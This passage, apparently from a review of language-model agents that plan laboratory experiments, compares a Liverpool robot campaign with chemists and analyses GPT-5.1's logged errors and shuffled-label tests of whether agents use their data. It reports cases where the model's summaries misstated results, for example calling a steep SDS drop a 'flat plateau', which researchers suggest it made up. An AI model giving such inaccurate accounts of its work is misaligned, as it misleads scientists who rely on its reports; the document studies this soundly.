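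The title can also be read as a general claim that chemists search better than language models. Supporting that claim would take repeated campaigns, because the chemists might have done worse on another attempt, or the model better. The 15 repeats of each recipe did not repeat the search that found it.

There are also fewer independent model results than there appear to be. Both endings of the main branch produced the same best recipe, but they shared their first six batches after the split, a total of 96 vials, and may have inherited the recipe from those batches rather than replicated it. Counting the two endings as one search leaves two model searches, which share 23 batches of history and differ in their instructions and in how much the researchers intervened.

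If the chemists and the model were equally good at searching, the chemists would still have the best of the three results one time in three. The model's two results, 117 and 103, average 110 and give an estimated standard deviation between searches of about 10. With only two values, the chemists' result would differ significantly from the model's in a standard 5 per cent test only if it were above about 264. The model's two results differ by 14, which is more than the difference of 9 between the chemists' result and the model's better one.

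The chemists' success also depended on the model. They started from its data, read its logs and built on its best combination of nanoCOF2 (an organic catalyst), ascorbic acid, platinum and SDS. Their result shows what chemists can do after a model has searched for 23 batches, but it doesn't show how they would have done from the beginning. A laboratory could reasonably take it as an argument for using both chemists and a model.

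### What the 20 restarts add

Yeow and colleagues also used their restarts at batches 1 and 24 to check how typical the model's choices were. They treated each recipe as a point in a space with 25 dimensions, one for each ingredient, and measured the distance between the average recipes of different batches. At batch 1, the batch that the laboratory ran was 0.17 from the restarts on average, and the restarts were 0.18 from one another. At batch 24, these distances were 0.05 and 0.07, so neither of the laboratory's batches was unusual.

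The robot did not make the recipes proposed in the restarts, so there were no hydrogen readings for the model to use in choosing a next batch. Two searches with similar first batches can still diverge over the next nine batches as their readings differ. An average can also obscure a rare recipe that determines a campaign's outcome. At batch 24, only 3 of the 320 proposals combined nanoCOF2 and nanoCOF4, as the model's eventual best recipe did.

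The restarts offer some support for the paper's title. Of the 320 proposals at batch 24, 194 used the existing combination with nanoCOF2, and it appeared in every restart. Only two used the chemists' winning combination, which has nanoCOF4 instead. The chemists' first hypothesis was that SDS might also help the other three nanoCOFs, and they tested it with nine vials, three for each. The model consistently favored the existing recipe at that point, despite an instruction to look for substantial improvements, so its choice was not just bad luck in one batch. However, the restarts cover only one decision in this campaign, and the model did eventually combine the two catalysts.

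### How much simulated campaigns vary

A full campaign is easy to repeat in a simulation, and Cissé and colleagues ran 20 with each method. The table shows how widely each method's final scores varied, out of a possible 28.37. The simulator had no noise, so the spread comes entirely from differences in how the campaigns searched.

| Method | Average final score | Standard deviation | Campaigns that found the optimum |
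|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian optimisation alone | 11.6 | 4.4 | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-5 alone | 21.3 | 4.6 | 1 of 20 |
| GPT-5 with Bayesian optimisation | 25.1 | 4.2 | 9 of 20 |
| o3 with Bayesian optimisation | 25.3 | 2.9 | 4 of 20 |
| o3 alone | 26.2 | 2.9 | 9 of 20 |

A laboratory that ran the GPT-5 hybrid once would have had a 45 per cent chance of finding the best possible recipe, but it could also have got the campaign that abandoned base too early and finished at 12.77. Either result would give a misleading picture of the method. Even 20 campaigns each are too few to rank the two hybrids by their averages, because the gap of 0.2 has a standard error of 1.1.

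Some of the spread has little to do with scientific judgement. In one campaign with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model repeatedly failed to put its first recipes in the right format, so the software used random ones instead, and the campaign ended at 9.25. In their supplement, Cissé and colleagues also compared three levels of reasoning effort, which control how much computation GPT-5 does before it answers. The hybrid averaged 26.7 at the low setting, with a standard deviation of 2.3. At the high setting, its average fell to 23.4 and its results varied more, with a standard deviation of 5.6.

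One campaign per method can be enough when the gap between methods is very large. If the scores are roughly normal, a single GPT-5 hybrid campaign would beat a single campaign of Bayesian optimisation alone about 99 per cent of the time. If o3 alone and GPT-5 alone each ran one campaign, the weaker method would come out ahead nearly one time in five. These figures are approximate because scores are capped at 28.37. The chemists led the main model branch by 9, which is 8 per cent of the model's result. That is small compared with the spread in the simulation, where the standard deviation for GPT-5 alone was 22 per cent of its average.

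The spread in the simulations doesn't apply directly to the robot campaign, which used a different catalyst and a newer model. The simulated campaigns also began with no data, whereas the Liverpool branches shared 23 batches, which should have made their results more alike. But the robot campaign's readings were noisy, and noise can send two otherwise similar searches in different directions.

The simulations also suggest that the rules of a contest, such as batch size, can affect who wins. With o3 alone, 9 of 20 campaigns found the optimum with batches of ten, 12 with batches of five, 13 with batches of three and 15 when the model chose one run at a time. The smaller batches came with shorter opening phases, so batch size may not be the only cause. On the Liverpool robot, the model had only ten chances to revise its plans over 160 vials. Smaller batches might also have helped the chemists,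 but they would have had to meet far more often, and ten rounds had already taken them almost 35 person-hours.

The number of runs matters in a similar way. Cissé and colleagues gave two model-only campaigns 500 runs each. Both levelled off below 25 after about 100 runs but reached the optimum at runs 323 and 339. Both would have counted as failures if the comparison had stopped at 160 runs.

A fair test of chemists against the model would need several complete campaigns on each side. The chemists' result was 126 and the model's average was 110, a gap of 16. If that is the true gap and the standard deviation between campaigns is 10, as the two Liverpool model results roughly suggest, the formula for comparing two averages gives about seven campaigns per side. At 160 vials per campaign, that is 2,240 vials, about two and a half times as many as the whole Liverpool study used.

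## Errors recorded in the step-by-step logs

The final retests in Liverpool measured how much hydrogen the winning recipes make, but could not show whether the statements GPT-5.1 wrote during the campaign were true. Checking a statement in one of the model's summaries requires finding the vials it refers to and working out what their results support. Yeow and colleagues did this for the whole campaign and published a list of the model's main errors, with a likely reason for all but one.

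The list has eight errors from the 47 batches that the model chose across all its branches. The researchers classed three as major, because they affected later experiments, and five as moderate, because the model corrected them in the next batch. The model writes each summary just before it chooses the next batch, so an error in the summary of batch 15 can affect experiments from batch 16 onward.

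### A plateau that was not flat

After batch 15, the leading recipe contained 0.5 mL of the surfactant SDS. The model wrote that changing the platinum solution or the SDS by up to 0.25 mL showed "a relatively flat optimum plateau". But vials with only 0.25 mL of SDS had consistently given readings of 4 to 5 micromoles, almost 50 per cent lower than vials with 0.5 mL. The model corrected the error in its summary of batch 19, calling the lower amount "strongly detrimental". By then it had chosen another four batches, or 64 vials, with the false statement in its record. The researchers class the error as major but don't estimate how many of the 64 vials it affected.

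Noise does not explain this mistake. In the team's later repeats of good recipes, the standard deviation was between 2 and 15 per cent of the average, so a consistent drop of almost half was easy to see. More replicates would only have made the drop clearer. The researchers suggest that the model may have made the statement up.

The wording also made the error harder to notice. A change of 0.25 mL halved the surfactant in this recipe, but it sounds minor and was the smallest step the experiment card allowed. The sentence also covers two ingredients, so a reader who checked only the platinum could have accepted the whole claim.

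A simple table listing the average reading and number of vials for each amount of SDS, with the other ingredients held fixed, would have revealed the error. The same kind of table is a good test of any claim that something is "flat", "robust" or "has no effect". Such a claim needs data that rule out a difference large enough to matter, and readers can't check this from a summary without numbers.

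### An unequal comparison and a miscounted salt

In batch 1 the model set out to compare four organic catalysts, nanoCOF1 to nanoCOF4, but it gave them different recipes:

| Catalyst | Catalyst suspension | Platinum solution | Ascorbic acid |
|---|---|---|---|
| nanoCOF1 | 0.25 mL | 0.5 mL | 2 mL |
| nanoCOF2 | 0.25 mL | 0.5 mL | 2 mL |
| nanoCOF3 | 0.25 mL | 0.5 mL | 1.5 mL |
| nanoCOF4 | 0.5 mL | 0.25 mL | 1 mL |

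Only the first two rows form a fair comparison. From the listed concentrations, nanoCOF4 had about a quarter as much platinum per milligram of catalyst as nanoCOF2, so a poor reading could have come from the catalyst, the platinum or the ascorbic acid. Dismissing nanoCOF4 on this evidence would have ruled out an ingredient of both the chemists' winning recipe and the model's best recipe. The model made a proper comparison in batches 2 and 3, with equal amounts throughout, so the researchers class the error as moderate. They could not identify a reason for it, and note that the model changed one ingredient at a time far more often than not. Software could have caught the problem before the robot started by listing every ingredient that differed between recipes meant to test the same hypothesis.

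The model made another error before the first vial was prepared, and it appears uncorrected in the list. The platinum solution contains 0.0072 mg per mL of chloroplatinic acid, which is only about 40 per cent platinum by mass, but the model counted all of it as platinum. The nanoCOF2 recipe in the table has 0.0207 mg of catalyst and 0.0036 mg of the platinum compound. Its true platinum loading is about 7 per cent of the catalyst's mass, but the model's method gives 17 per cent, which is above the 15 per cent that the model had found recommended in the literature.

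The model overestimated the platinum in each vial and so added too little to reach its target. The researchers class the error as major, but they describe it as underestimating the loading, which is the opposite of what the arithmetic shows. Comparisons between recipes remained valid because the error inflated every calculated loading by the same factor, but it undermined comparisons with published work and any claim that a recipe had reached the recommended loading.

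Repeating the model's reasoning and looking for agreement would not have exposed this error. When the researchers restarted batch 1 twenty times, the model attempted the calculation in 35 per cent of the restarts and made the same mistake in most of those. Calculating the loadings in code from the chemical formula and the concentration of the solution would provide a check. A series of vials with increasing platinum would also have shown whether more platinum helped, even if the model mislabelled the amounts.

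### When the analysis tool fails

The model analyses its data by writing short programs, which a separate tool called a code interpreter runs on the campaign's records. When the tool fails, the model can still write a summary from whatever text it has, and that summary may sound as confident as any other. The model's context window also limits how much text it can take in at once. The researchers attribute five of their eight entries to a failed tool, and three of those five also to the limited context window.

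The model's summary of batch 9 incorrectly gave batch 8 as the latest batch. It also listed changes to ascorbic acid and SDS as untested, although the model had tested them in batch 8. Much of batch 10 then duplicated batch 9. A program that counted the batches and searched the earlier recipes would have caught both errors.

Batch 13 was an exact copy of batch 12. The software did not block the order because the experiment card had to allow duplicate recipes for the model to order replicates. A better rule would accept repeats only with a stated purpose and flag any batch identical to the previous one. The sixteen vials still gave each recipe in batch 12 a second reading, and the differences between the paired readings could be used to estimate the noise and any shift between the two batches. But the model would have misrepresented how the repeats came about if it had called them planned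 replicates.

The most damaging error came late in the main model branch. The model had found that 1.25 mL of platinum solution worked best under the 15-minute illumination, but in its summary of batch 29 it went back to 0.5 mL, the amount in the old 60-minute recipe. This affected all four remaining batches. Two batches later, the model wrote that three batches were left when there were two.

When the researchers reran those four batches with a new prompt, the error came back. The first rerun batch used 0.5 mL of platinum solution, which did not match the model's stated rationale. The model's next summary correctly gave 1.25 mL, but the summary before the last batch went back to 0.5 mL, and all sixteen final vials used the outdated amount. Across both endings, the error affected six of the eight final batches. This may help explain why both endings produced the same best recipe, and it means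 the main branch's result reflects faults in the platform as well as the model's chemical judgement.

The way the data were stored may have contributed. The model received the amount of hydrogen in each vial, which is naturally larger after a 60-minute run than after a 15-minute one. The old leading recipes had recorded values of about 8.75 or more, while a recipe that makes 117 micromoles per hour would have a value of only about 4.3 after 15 minutes. Sorting the whole record by hydrogen would therefore put the outdated recipes at the top. The researchers don't give this as a cause, but recording the illumination time with every run and ranking only the runs made under the current conditions would be an easy remedy.

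A software fault can also make a language model seem bad at planning experiments. The simulated Gemini 2.5 Flash campaign that Cissé and colleagues call run (i) ended at 9.25 because of wrongly formatted recipes, while 20 campaigns with the same method averaged 20.7. The model's strategy, recorded in the log, was reasonable, but random recipes replaced its own in the first five batches, which made up 50 of the 150 runs. Bayesian optimisation alone also started with 50 random runs and averaged 11.6, so the result of run (i) was close to what one would expect after such a start.

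By the end of run (i), the model had concluded that the dyes and surfactants were useless or harmful in this system at the amounts tested. Cissé and colleagues judge this broadly correct, although it came too late to help. The model limited its claim to one system and one range of amounts, so it did not overclaim. Its stated reason, that the best recipe contained none of these substances, was weaker, because one recipe that lacks five ingredients cannot show what each of them does. Paired runs with and without each ingredient would have supported the conclusion directly.

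In another set of simulations, the researchers supplied a file of helpful hypotheses, and one campaign did unusually badly. Its log showed that the software had never loaded the file. In both cases, someone who saw only the final score would have blamed the wrong cause.

### A detector limit hidden in the numbers

The list of model errors leaves out detector saturation because the model received only peak areas and could not have seen the split peaks. The researchers saw splitting at a raw reading of 8.95, equivalent to 61 micromoles per hour, and set the limit slightly lower, at 8.75.

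The researchers' example of a split peak is vial 142, which belongs to batch 9 at sixteen vials per batch. They told the model about the problem only after batch 20, so unreliable readings had been in the record for about twelve batches.

Detector saturation may also have made the platinum results in batch 15, described as a "flat plateau", look flatter than they were. If readings of 4 to 5 were almost half those of the leading recipe, that recipe read somewhere between 8 and 10, close to the detector's limit, where saturation compresses the differences between readings. Saturation does not explain the mistaken claim about SDS, because the low readings were well within the detector's range. If saturation reduced the high readings, the true drop was larger than the recorded one.

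When the researchers told the model about the fault, they said they expected the relative performance of the recipes to stay comparable at the shorter illumination. That was a reasonable guess for recipes below the detector's limit, but recipes above it could not be ranked because the detector was saturated. Recipes with more platinum later did well, which suggests that the old ranking did not fully hold, although the change in illumination time could also have changed which recipe was best.

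A log can still show signs of saturation if the best readings from different recipes cluster just below the same value. A real plateau produces the same pattern, so the log alone isn't enough to tell them apart. The laboratory has to inject known amounts of hydrogen, up to and beyond the highest reading, and check that the peak area keeps rising in proportion. It can also warn the model whenever a peak has an abnormal shape.

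### Sorting errors by cause

The researchers label errors "major" or "moderate" by how long they lasted, but not quite consistently. They call the final return to 0.5 mL of platinum solution moderate, although it affected every vial in the last batch and there was no later batch in which to correct it. They also call the miscount in batch 9 moderate, although it led to duplicated vials in batch 10. An error's duration is useful for estimating how many runs were wasted, but not for deciding what to fix.

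The plateau, the unequal comparison and the miscounted salt are errors of inference, in which the model had the information it needed but reasoned badly from it. The other five entries are failures of memory or tools, and the saturated detector is a failure of measurement. Only errors of inference can be overclaiming in the strict sense, and the plateau is the clearest case. The unequal comparison would be overclaiming only if the model ranked the four catalysts based on it, and the researchers don't report that it did.

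Errors of inference and tool failures need different remedies. Stricter statistical rules would not help a model whose analysis tool has crashed, and a more reliable tool would not stop a model from calling a steep drop flat. The two can be hard to tell apart, because the causes in the list are the researchers' judgements and a false sentence looks the same in a log whether it came from bad reasoning or from missing data. One practical test is to check whether the log shows a calculation. If a program ran successfully and its output contradicts the summary, the error is in the inference, but if no program ran, the summary has no analysis to support it.

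The list can't be used to calculate an error rate, because it covers only the errors that the researchers considered important, and they don't say how many statements they checked. Some of them had also competed against the model, and they published no matching list of the chemists' mistakes. The chemists may have made some too. Their notes put the ratio of platinum to catalyst in one recipe at 7.5 per cent, but the listed concentrations give about 12 per cent for the platinum compound and 5 per cent for the metal itself. The chemists may have used a convention that they don't explain. The team has published annotated copies of the model's logs, so others can check the researchers' judgements.

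### Reading logs with another language model

Reading hundreds of long transcripts by hand is not feasible, so *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to read them. Its benchmark places an agent in a simulated world with unfamiliar laws of motion. The agent releases particles and observes their paths for up to sixteen rounds, then submits a written explanation and a program that predicts new paths. On the eleven public worlds, 50 attempts by Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 missed the required prediction accuracy, and the researchers analysed all of them.

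Claude Opus 4.7 analyzes each attempt in two stages. First, it reads the full transcript, often more than 10,000 lines, together with the true law. It then writes a short record with one sentence on the law the agent submitted, one on the key mistake, and a list of one to six specific failures found in the transcript. In the second stage, it uses this record to give the attempt two labels, returning to the transcript only if the record is ambiguous.

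One label names the ability whose absence most plausibly changed the outcome. There are seven to choose from:

- considering the right kind of law
- designing experiments that separate rival hypotheses
- telling a real effect from noise
- acting on warnings from the tool that fits the law's parameters
- writing code that matches the stated reasoning
- handling particles that pass very close to each other in the simulation
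- knowing when to stop experimenting

The other label records where the attempt went wrong. It can be prior knowledge (the agent never considered the right class of hypothesis), perception (it never extracted the signal from the data), reasoning (it drew the wrong inference), execution (it had the right idea but wrote the wrong code) or self-monitoring (it met a contradiction and did not act on it).

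Some of these failures closely resemble the Liverpool errors. In one attempt, an agent concluded that a particle's acceleration did not depend on one of its properties, although no experiment had varied that property while holding the others fixed. The batch 1 comparison of catalysts had the same weakness. In other attempts, Claude described the physics correctly but submitted code that did something else, much as GPT-5.1 ordered recipes that did not match its rationale.

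Wiemann and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their labelling. One of the two models under study also assigns the labels, so the researchers released the output for every attempt to let others audit it. They designed the categories by hand in advance. Each attempt gets only one main category, even when two abilities failed together, so the counts show where failures were most prominent and do not rule out other causes. In the plateau error, for example, the model may have missed the drop in the data, misread it, or ignored the contradiction for four batches, and the label would depend on which of these the analyst chose to emphasise.

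The second stage works from summaries, so if the first stage misdescribes a transcript, the second will usually repeat the mistake, just as an Opsight campaign can repeat a false sentence from an earlier batch. The method also covers only attempts with inaccurate predictions, which leaves out agents that predicted well but explained badly. Those are the cases where a good score could most easily make an unsupported explanation seem credible.

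The method requires giving the analyst the true law, so a laboratory studying an unsolved chemical system could not copy it directly. Knowing the law can also make a missed clue look more obvious in hindsight than it was. The categories don't cover saturated detectors or crashed analysis tools. An automated reader in a laboratory would have to compare each statement with the data available at the time. Ordinary software could do much of that work, because counting batches, matching recipes and calculating averages require no interpretation.

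### Signs to look for in a log

The table lists signs of possible error that a reader or a program can look for, with a check for each. A statement that shows one of these signs may still be right.

| Sign in the log | Possible fault | Check |
|---|---|---|
| "Flat", "robust" or "no effect", with no figures | Inference | Average the readings at each amount, with other ingredients fixed, and see what size of difference the data rule out |
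| Several ingredients change under one hypothesis | Inference | List every difference between the recipes, then run a matched control |
| An ingredient is blamed because the best recipe lacks it | Inference | Run the same recipe with and without the ingredient |
| A concentration or loading is said to match the literature | Inference | Recalculate it in code from the formula and the stock solution |
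| The batch number or remaining budget is wrong | Memory or tool | Have the software count and insert the correct figures |
| "Not yet tested" | Memory or tool | Search all earlier recipes |
| A batch repeats the previous one without a stated purpose | Tool | Compare the batches before the robot starts |
| The recipes do not match the stated rationale | Memory or tool | Compare the amounts in the rationale with the order |
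| The "best recipe" comes from before a change in conditions | Memory or tool | Rank only runs made under the current conditions |
| The top readings bunch just below one value | Measurement | Measure known standards above that value and inspect the raw signal |
| Early recipes have no hypothesis attached | Software | Record whether the model, the optimiser or a random fallback chose each recipe |

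## Whether the agent uses its data or its prior knowledge

A language model is trained on a great deal of published science, so it starts a campaign with expectations about what will work. When it later writes that a run confirmed a hypothesis, it may be describing the run's results or repeating what it expected beforehand. Readers can't tell which from the log, or from the final score if the hypothesis is true.

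An agent can reasonably rely on its prior knowledge. In the earlier yield example, a lead of 15 in a single comparison was very weak evidence. An agent that was 90 per cent sure that an ingredient raises the yield by 15 should be only 92 per cent sure after such a result. It can reasonably keep using the ingredient, but calling the effect "confirmed" would be misleading, because the result added only two percentage points to its confidence.

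### The shuffled-label test

Researchers can test whether an agent's choices depend on its results by giving it false ones. They use a dataset in which every candidate has already been measured, so software can look up results without a laboratory. In the normal version, the agent picks a batch of candidates, learns which were hits and picks the next batch. In the shuffled version, the software first reassigns the results at random among the candidates. If 8 of 100 genes were hits, 8 genes are still labeled as hits after the shuffle, but most of them are the wrong ones.

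The software uses the true results to count the agent's hits in both versions. An agent that learns from its data should find fewer hits when the labels are shuffled, while one that uses only prior knowledge should find about the same number either way.

A drop in performance after shuffling is easier to interpret than no drop. If performance doesn't drop, the agent may have ignored its results, but the data may also contain no pattern learnable in a few batches, or the study may have too few campaigns to detect a difference. Running a statistical method on the same data helps show whether there was something to learn. A version in which the agent receives no results is also useful, because shuffled labels can mislead an agent that trusts them.

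### No loss on five gene screens

Gupta and colleagues applied the test to BioDiscoveryAgent, an existing system in which a language model picks genes to switch off in human cells. A hit is a gene whose loss strongly changes some property of the cell, such as its production of an immune signal. Each of the five datasets covers more than 18,000 genes, and the agent could test five batches of 128 genes. The table averages the published results, each based on five campaigns, over the five datasets.

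| Model | Hits with true results | Hits with shuffled results |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.5 | 39.1 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 27.8 | 30.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.1 | 54.1 |

Picking genes at random finds about 30 hits, so Qwen showed no useful knowledge from either its training or its results. Claude beat random choice by a wide margin and did equally well when the results it received were false, so its advantage came from its prior knowledge.

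The study is small but can still rule out a large effect. Treating the five datasets as a sample gives a 95 per cent interval of about −5 to +3 hits for Claude's gain from true results. The interval is rough, partly because two of the datasets come from the same screen.

A method could learn from the results, at least if it had good information about the genes. Linear UCB, a statistical method that favours candidates with a high or very uncertain predicted score, averaged 84 hits with numerical descriptions of genes drawn from cancer-cell data and 45 with descriptions extracted from Llama. A Gaussian process, the other statistical method, found about 148 hits on one dataset but fewer than random choice on the other four. The better of the two methods beat the Llama and Qwen agents in nine of ten comparisons, but neither method reliably beat them on its own.

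Gupta and colleagues also searched three molecular datasets for molecules with high values of a property such as solubility in water. They reported no shuffled version for these datasets. Instead they compared the statistical methods with their own hybrid, in which the language model names a few promising candidates and software tests their nearest untested neighbours. On the largest molecular dataset, Linear UCB found 283 hits and the hybrid with Claude 4 Sonnet found 190. The hybrid's search was weaker, but this doesn't show that the model ignored its results. The evidence that models are insensitive to their results comes only from the gene datasets, and the abstract in the conference proceedings limits that conclusion to open-source models.

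A published trace of the hybrid shows that a model's description of its reasoning can reveal little about how it used its data. After the first batch, the model wrote that it would "update our prior probabilities based on the hits", but no probability calculation appears in the log. The model then named the first five genes in the list of hits it had just received, in the same order. It left out the gene with the strongest score, miscounted the 13 hits as 11, and gave a range of scores that omitted all the negative ones. Though this was a crude use of the data, the next batch still found more than 50 hits, because the software searched around genes that really were hits.

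### A newer model that lost its advantage

*Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?* (Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion with newer models. The study used Cell Painting data, which are microscope measurements of how stained cells change after researchers switch off a gene. The agent looked for genes that significantly changed one chosen feature of the cells, such as the brightness of the nucleus. It could test ten batches of 100 genes from a library of about 8,000. The study ran 800 simulated campaigns, with ten repeats for each combination of eight methods and ten target features.

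| How the genes were chosen | Average hits |
|---|---|
| At random | 11.0 |
| Gaussian process | 19.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no results | 20.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, shuffled results | 18.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, true results | 29.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, true results, cell profiles and hypothesis register | 31.4 |

The headline gain of 53.4 per cent compares the last agent with the one that received no results. Besides hit labels, the last agent saw which other features of the cell each gene had changed, and it kept a register of hypotheses from batch to batch. The simpler agent gives the cleaner test of whether an agent uses its data, because Wainrib and colleagues also ran it with shuffled labels. It found 29.3 hits with true labels and 18.4 with shuffled ones, and it did better with true labels on all ten features.

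This control rules out some other explanations for the gain. The gain cannot come from a longer prompt, because the shuffled prompt had the same structure and length. It also cannot come from knowing how many genes had been hits, because shuffling within each batch preserved that number. If the model saw the dataset in training, every version could score higher, but that would not by itself make true labels better than false ones. The control does not rule out the possibility that the true hits help the model recall a published analysis of the same data.

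The test also covers the whole system, not just the language model. Software counted the first letters of the successful genes' names and gave the model the five most common prefixes. Related genes often have similar names, so the software had already found some of the pattern. The published comparison can't separate the effect of this hint from the model's own reasoning.

With false labels, the average was not significantly lower than with no results, but hits on the hardest feature fell from 12.8 to 7.6. The agent had pursued gene families that only appeared successful. The results in this dataset are fixed, so repeating a test always gives the same answer, and Wainrib and colleagues caution that noisy measurements could reduce the advantage. If such an agent logs a finding as "confirmed", the word probably does reflect its readings, including any misleading ones.

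Averages over repeated campaigns showed that the agent learned from its results, but a single trace in which it appears to learn is weak evidence. In one campaign, the agent given true results noticed two hits connected with the cell's system for disposing of proteins, turned to related genes and found six hits in its seventh batch. In the published trace for the same target, the agent given no results also found six hits in its seventh batch.

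### Why the two studies differ

The model's generation is one likely reason. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, given the same task and prompts as Sonnet 4.6, true results raised the average only from 20.1 to 21.8, which was not significant. When the older model received results, 45 per cent of its proposals were real genes that were not in the library of available genes, compared with 9 per cent for the newer model. The software filled those places at random, so Sonnet 4.5 may have drawn sensible conclusions but failed to carry them out. Since the upgrade also changed the model's knowledge and reasoning, the comparison doesn't establish which improvement mattered.

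The tasks also differed. Wainrib and colleagues point out that the Cell Painting data have strong patterns within gene families, so one hit is a good guide to the next. Their agent also had twice as many batches, which gave it more chances to use what it had learned. They suggest that their larger number of repeats helped too, but this can explain little of the disagreement, because a gain of 50 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have been about 27 hits, far outside the interval of −5 to +3.

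Neither team ran Sonnet 4.6 on the five older gene datasets with true and shuffled labels. That experiment would show how much of the difference comes from the model. For now, laboratories should treat sensitivity to results as specific to a model and task, and check it in their own system. They should not assume from the earlier finding that current models ignore their data, or from the later one that every loop built on a current model uses its data well.

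Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues (2026), in *Biology-in-the-loop*, call the evidence conflicting and designed their system not to depend on either answer. A language model chooses the first three batches of genes, when prior knowledge is most useful. A second model, trained on 1,349 past screens to make use of results, then takes over. In one example, the second model's next batch contained 11 hits when it received the earlier results and 7 when the researchers withheld them.

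### Replaying one decision

Counting final discoveries is an indirect way to test whether a model used its results, because the model might respond to them in a way that neither helps nor harms the search. Chan and Mora Jimenez (2026), in *Prior or Feedback?*, tested the model's next decision instead. Their agent, based on DeepSeek's V4 Pro model, had 20 trials to find good settings for retraining a neural network that predicts physical flows. The researchers returned to points in completed campaigns, shuffled the scores among the settings already tried, and had the model make its next proposal again.

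A language model may change its answer when anything in the prompt changes, so as a control, the researchers rewrote the same scores in another notation, such as 1.29e-2 for 0.0129. This typically changed the proposal no more than the model's ordinary variation did. Shuffling moved the proposal further than rewriting did in all 18 campaigns tested, typically by about as much as changing one of the twelve settings to a different option.

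Prior knowledge also mattered. The model's first proposal, made before it had seen any scores, typically beat 92 per cent of randomly chosen settings. Chan and Mora Jimenez conclude that the model used both the scores and its prior knowledge, but they warn that its response to the scores was not necessarily rational.

*FGSS-BO* (2026) reports a shuffled test that can't settle whether its system uses its data. The test shuffled only the results used to update the system's record of hypotheses. The final score was 0.0275 higher with true results, but with only six pairs of campaigns, the 95 per cent interval ran from −0.023 to 0.085. The part of the system that predicts outcomes received the true results throughout, so even a precise finding of no difference would not show that the whole system ignored its data.

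### What the supplied papers changed

Yeow and colleagues at Liverpool tested the effect of prior belief by changing what the model read before it started. Besides the 20 restarts with their background files, they ran 20 without them. SDS appeared in the first batch in 14 of the restarts with the files, but in only 4 of those without. Without the files, the model's own search found the key study of these organic catalysts in a quarter of the restarts. In half of them it found a different paper, which reported that SDS strongly reduced hydrogen production in a similar system.

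The reading material therefore strongly influenced whether the model predicted that SDS would help, before the robot had prepared any samples. If the model writes in its log that the first SDS results "confirmed" a benefit, a reader should check where the prediction came from. A paper and a new measurement that agree are two pieces of evidence, and the model's confidence doesn't add a third if it came from the same paper.

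All 20 restarts at batch 24 proposed the SDS combination, which had made up only 2 of the 320 recipes proposed at the start, even with the files. This suggests that the model did not simply keep its first opinion. But the restarts had all inherited the model's own summaries along with the hydrogen readings, so they may have agreed because of the readings or because they had all read the same conclusion. Repeating the restarts with the readings shuffled, and separately with the summaries removed, would distinguish the two explanations without using any vials.

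### Hypotheses that were wrong from the start

Cissé and colleagues gave a hybrid of o3 and Bayesian optimisation a file of deliberately bad advice about their simulated hydrogen experiment. Five of the file's six hypotheses reversed what the researchers knew to be true, including one that recommended adding dyes. After 25 runs, the average best output was 2.0 micromoles per hour with the file and 10.5 without it. After 150 runs, it was 20.8 with the file and 25.3 without it.

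The researchers judged that 19 of the 20 campaigns recovered at least partly. In the campaign labelled run (vi), the model wrote after 60 runs that dyes suppressed the output. It dropped them and finished at 27.94, close to the maximum of 28.37. Bayesian optimisation chose some of the runs in these campaigns, so the recoveries may not be entirely due to the language model.

In run (vii), the model kept the dyes to the end. Its final recommendations included checking whether one dye had broken down during the runs and, if so, trying more stable ones. This is reasonable in a real laboratory, where dyes do degrade, but here it let the model explain poor results without giving up the hypothesis. "Confirmed" in a log is weak evidence if the model would have explained away any other outcome, so a reader should look for hypotheses that the same model abandoned and the results that led it to abandon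 them.

Prior knowledge can also improve early results but worsen later ones. Cissé and colleagues gave their own 2020 paper on the reaction to a hybrid method that uses GPT-5. After 25 runs, the average was 18.5 with the paper and 7.5 without it. After 150 runs, it was 21.8 with the paper and 25.1 without it. None of the 20 campaigns with the paper found the optimum, while nine without it did. The researchers suspect that a remark about salt misled the model. They had reported in the paper that salt helped slightly but that they had left it out, whereas later experiments showed that the best recipe needs it. The best recipes contained an average of 0.34 mL of salt solution in campaigns with the paper and 0.96 mL in those without the paper.

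The shuffled-label test could miss this kind of problem. A model can respond correctly to every result it receives and still keep a false belief because it orders few of the runs that would contradict it. For a claim that an ingredient is unhelpful, the first thing to check is how many runs contained it. Telling the model to disregard the literature is not a dependable remedy. GPT-5 was told not to search for papers in each of 20 campaigns and obeyed in only half of them, so anyone measuring the effect of a source should remove the model's access to it.

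### Going straight to the answer

In another test, Cissé and colleagues supplied a file of 1,027 earlier laboratory experiments that included the best recipe. A chemist would probably begin by repeating that recipe. The hybrid with GPT-5 did so in 8 of 20 campaigns, and the hybrid with the newer GPT-5.2 did so in 18. All 20 GPT-5.2 campaigns eventually reached the optimum, compared with 11 of the GPT-5 campaigns.

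This is a real improvement in using data, but only in finding the best row in a table. The campaign had produced no results when the model made its choice. The simulator was fitted to the same 1,027 experiments, so a high output from the first run was almost guaranteed and gave no independent support for the recipe. If a log from such a campaign calls the recipe "confirmed", this means only that the simulator agrees with the data used to build it. On a robot, the same first run would be a real confirmation run, and the reading could well fall below the old record.

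### Testing the verdict itself

These studies measured the agents' choices or scores. None tested whether an agent's use of the word "confirmed" depends on the data. A model might move to better recipes in response to its readings while still giving the explanation it started with.

A laboratory could adapt the replay method to check this. Suppose the model concluded in its log that SDS raised the output, after comparing several vials containing SDS with several matched vials without it. The laboratory would remove earlier summaries from the record, so that the model couldn't copy its old verdict, then swap the readings between the two groups and have the model write the summary again. If the model still concludes that SDS helped, its verdict did not come from the readings. Because the model's answers vary, the laboratory would need to repeat both the true and the swapped versions, perhaps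 20 times each as in the Liverpool restarts.

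## Confirming hypotheses after one run and stopping too early

An agent can accept a hypothesis after one run, compare runs that differ in several ways, or settle on the first approach that works. In each case, the agent misreads a result and then bases its next experiments on that misreading. For example, an agent that wrongly credits an ingredient with an improvement may include it in every later recipe, and so never try the recipe without it, which could correct the mistake.

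Most of the evidence comes from computational studies, in which agents write and run machine-learning code or experiment in simulated worlds. Fewer studies involve physical experiments. They include the Liverpool campaign and a study of ceramics at Johns Hopkins University.

### Accepting a hypothesis after one run

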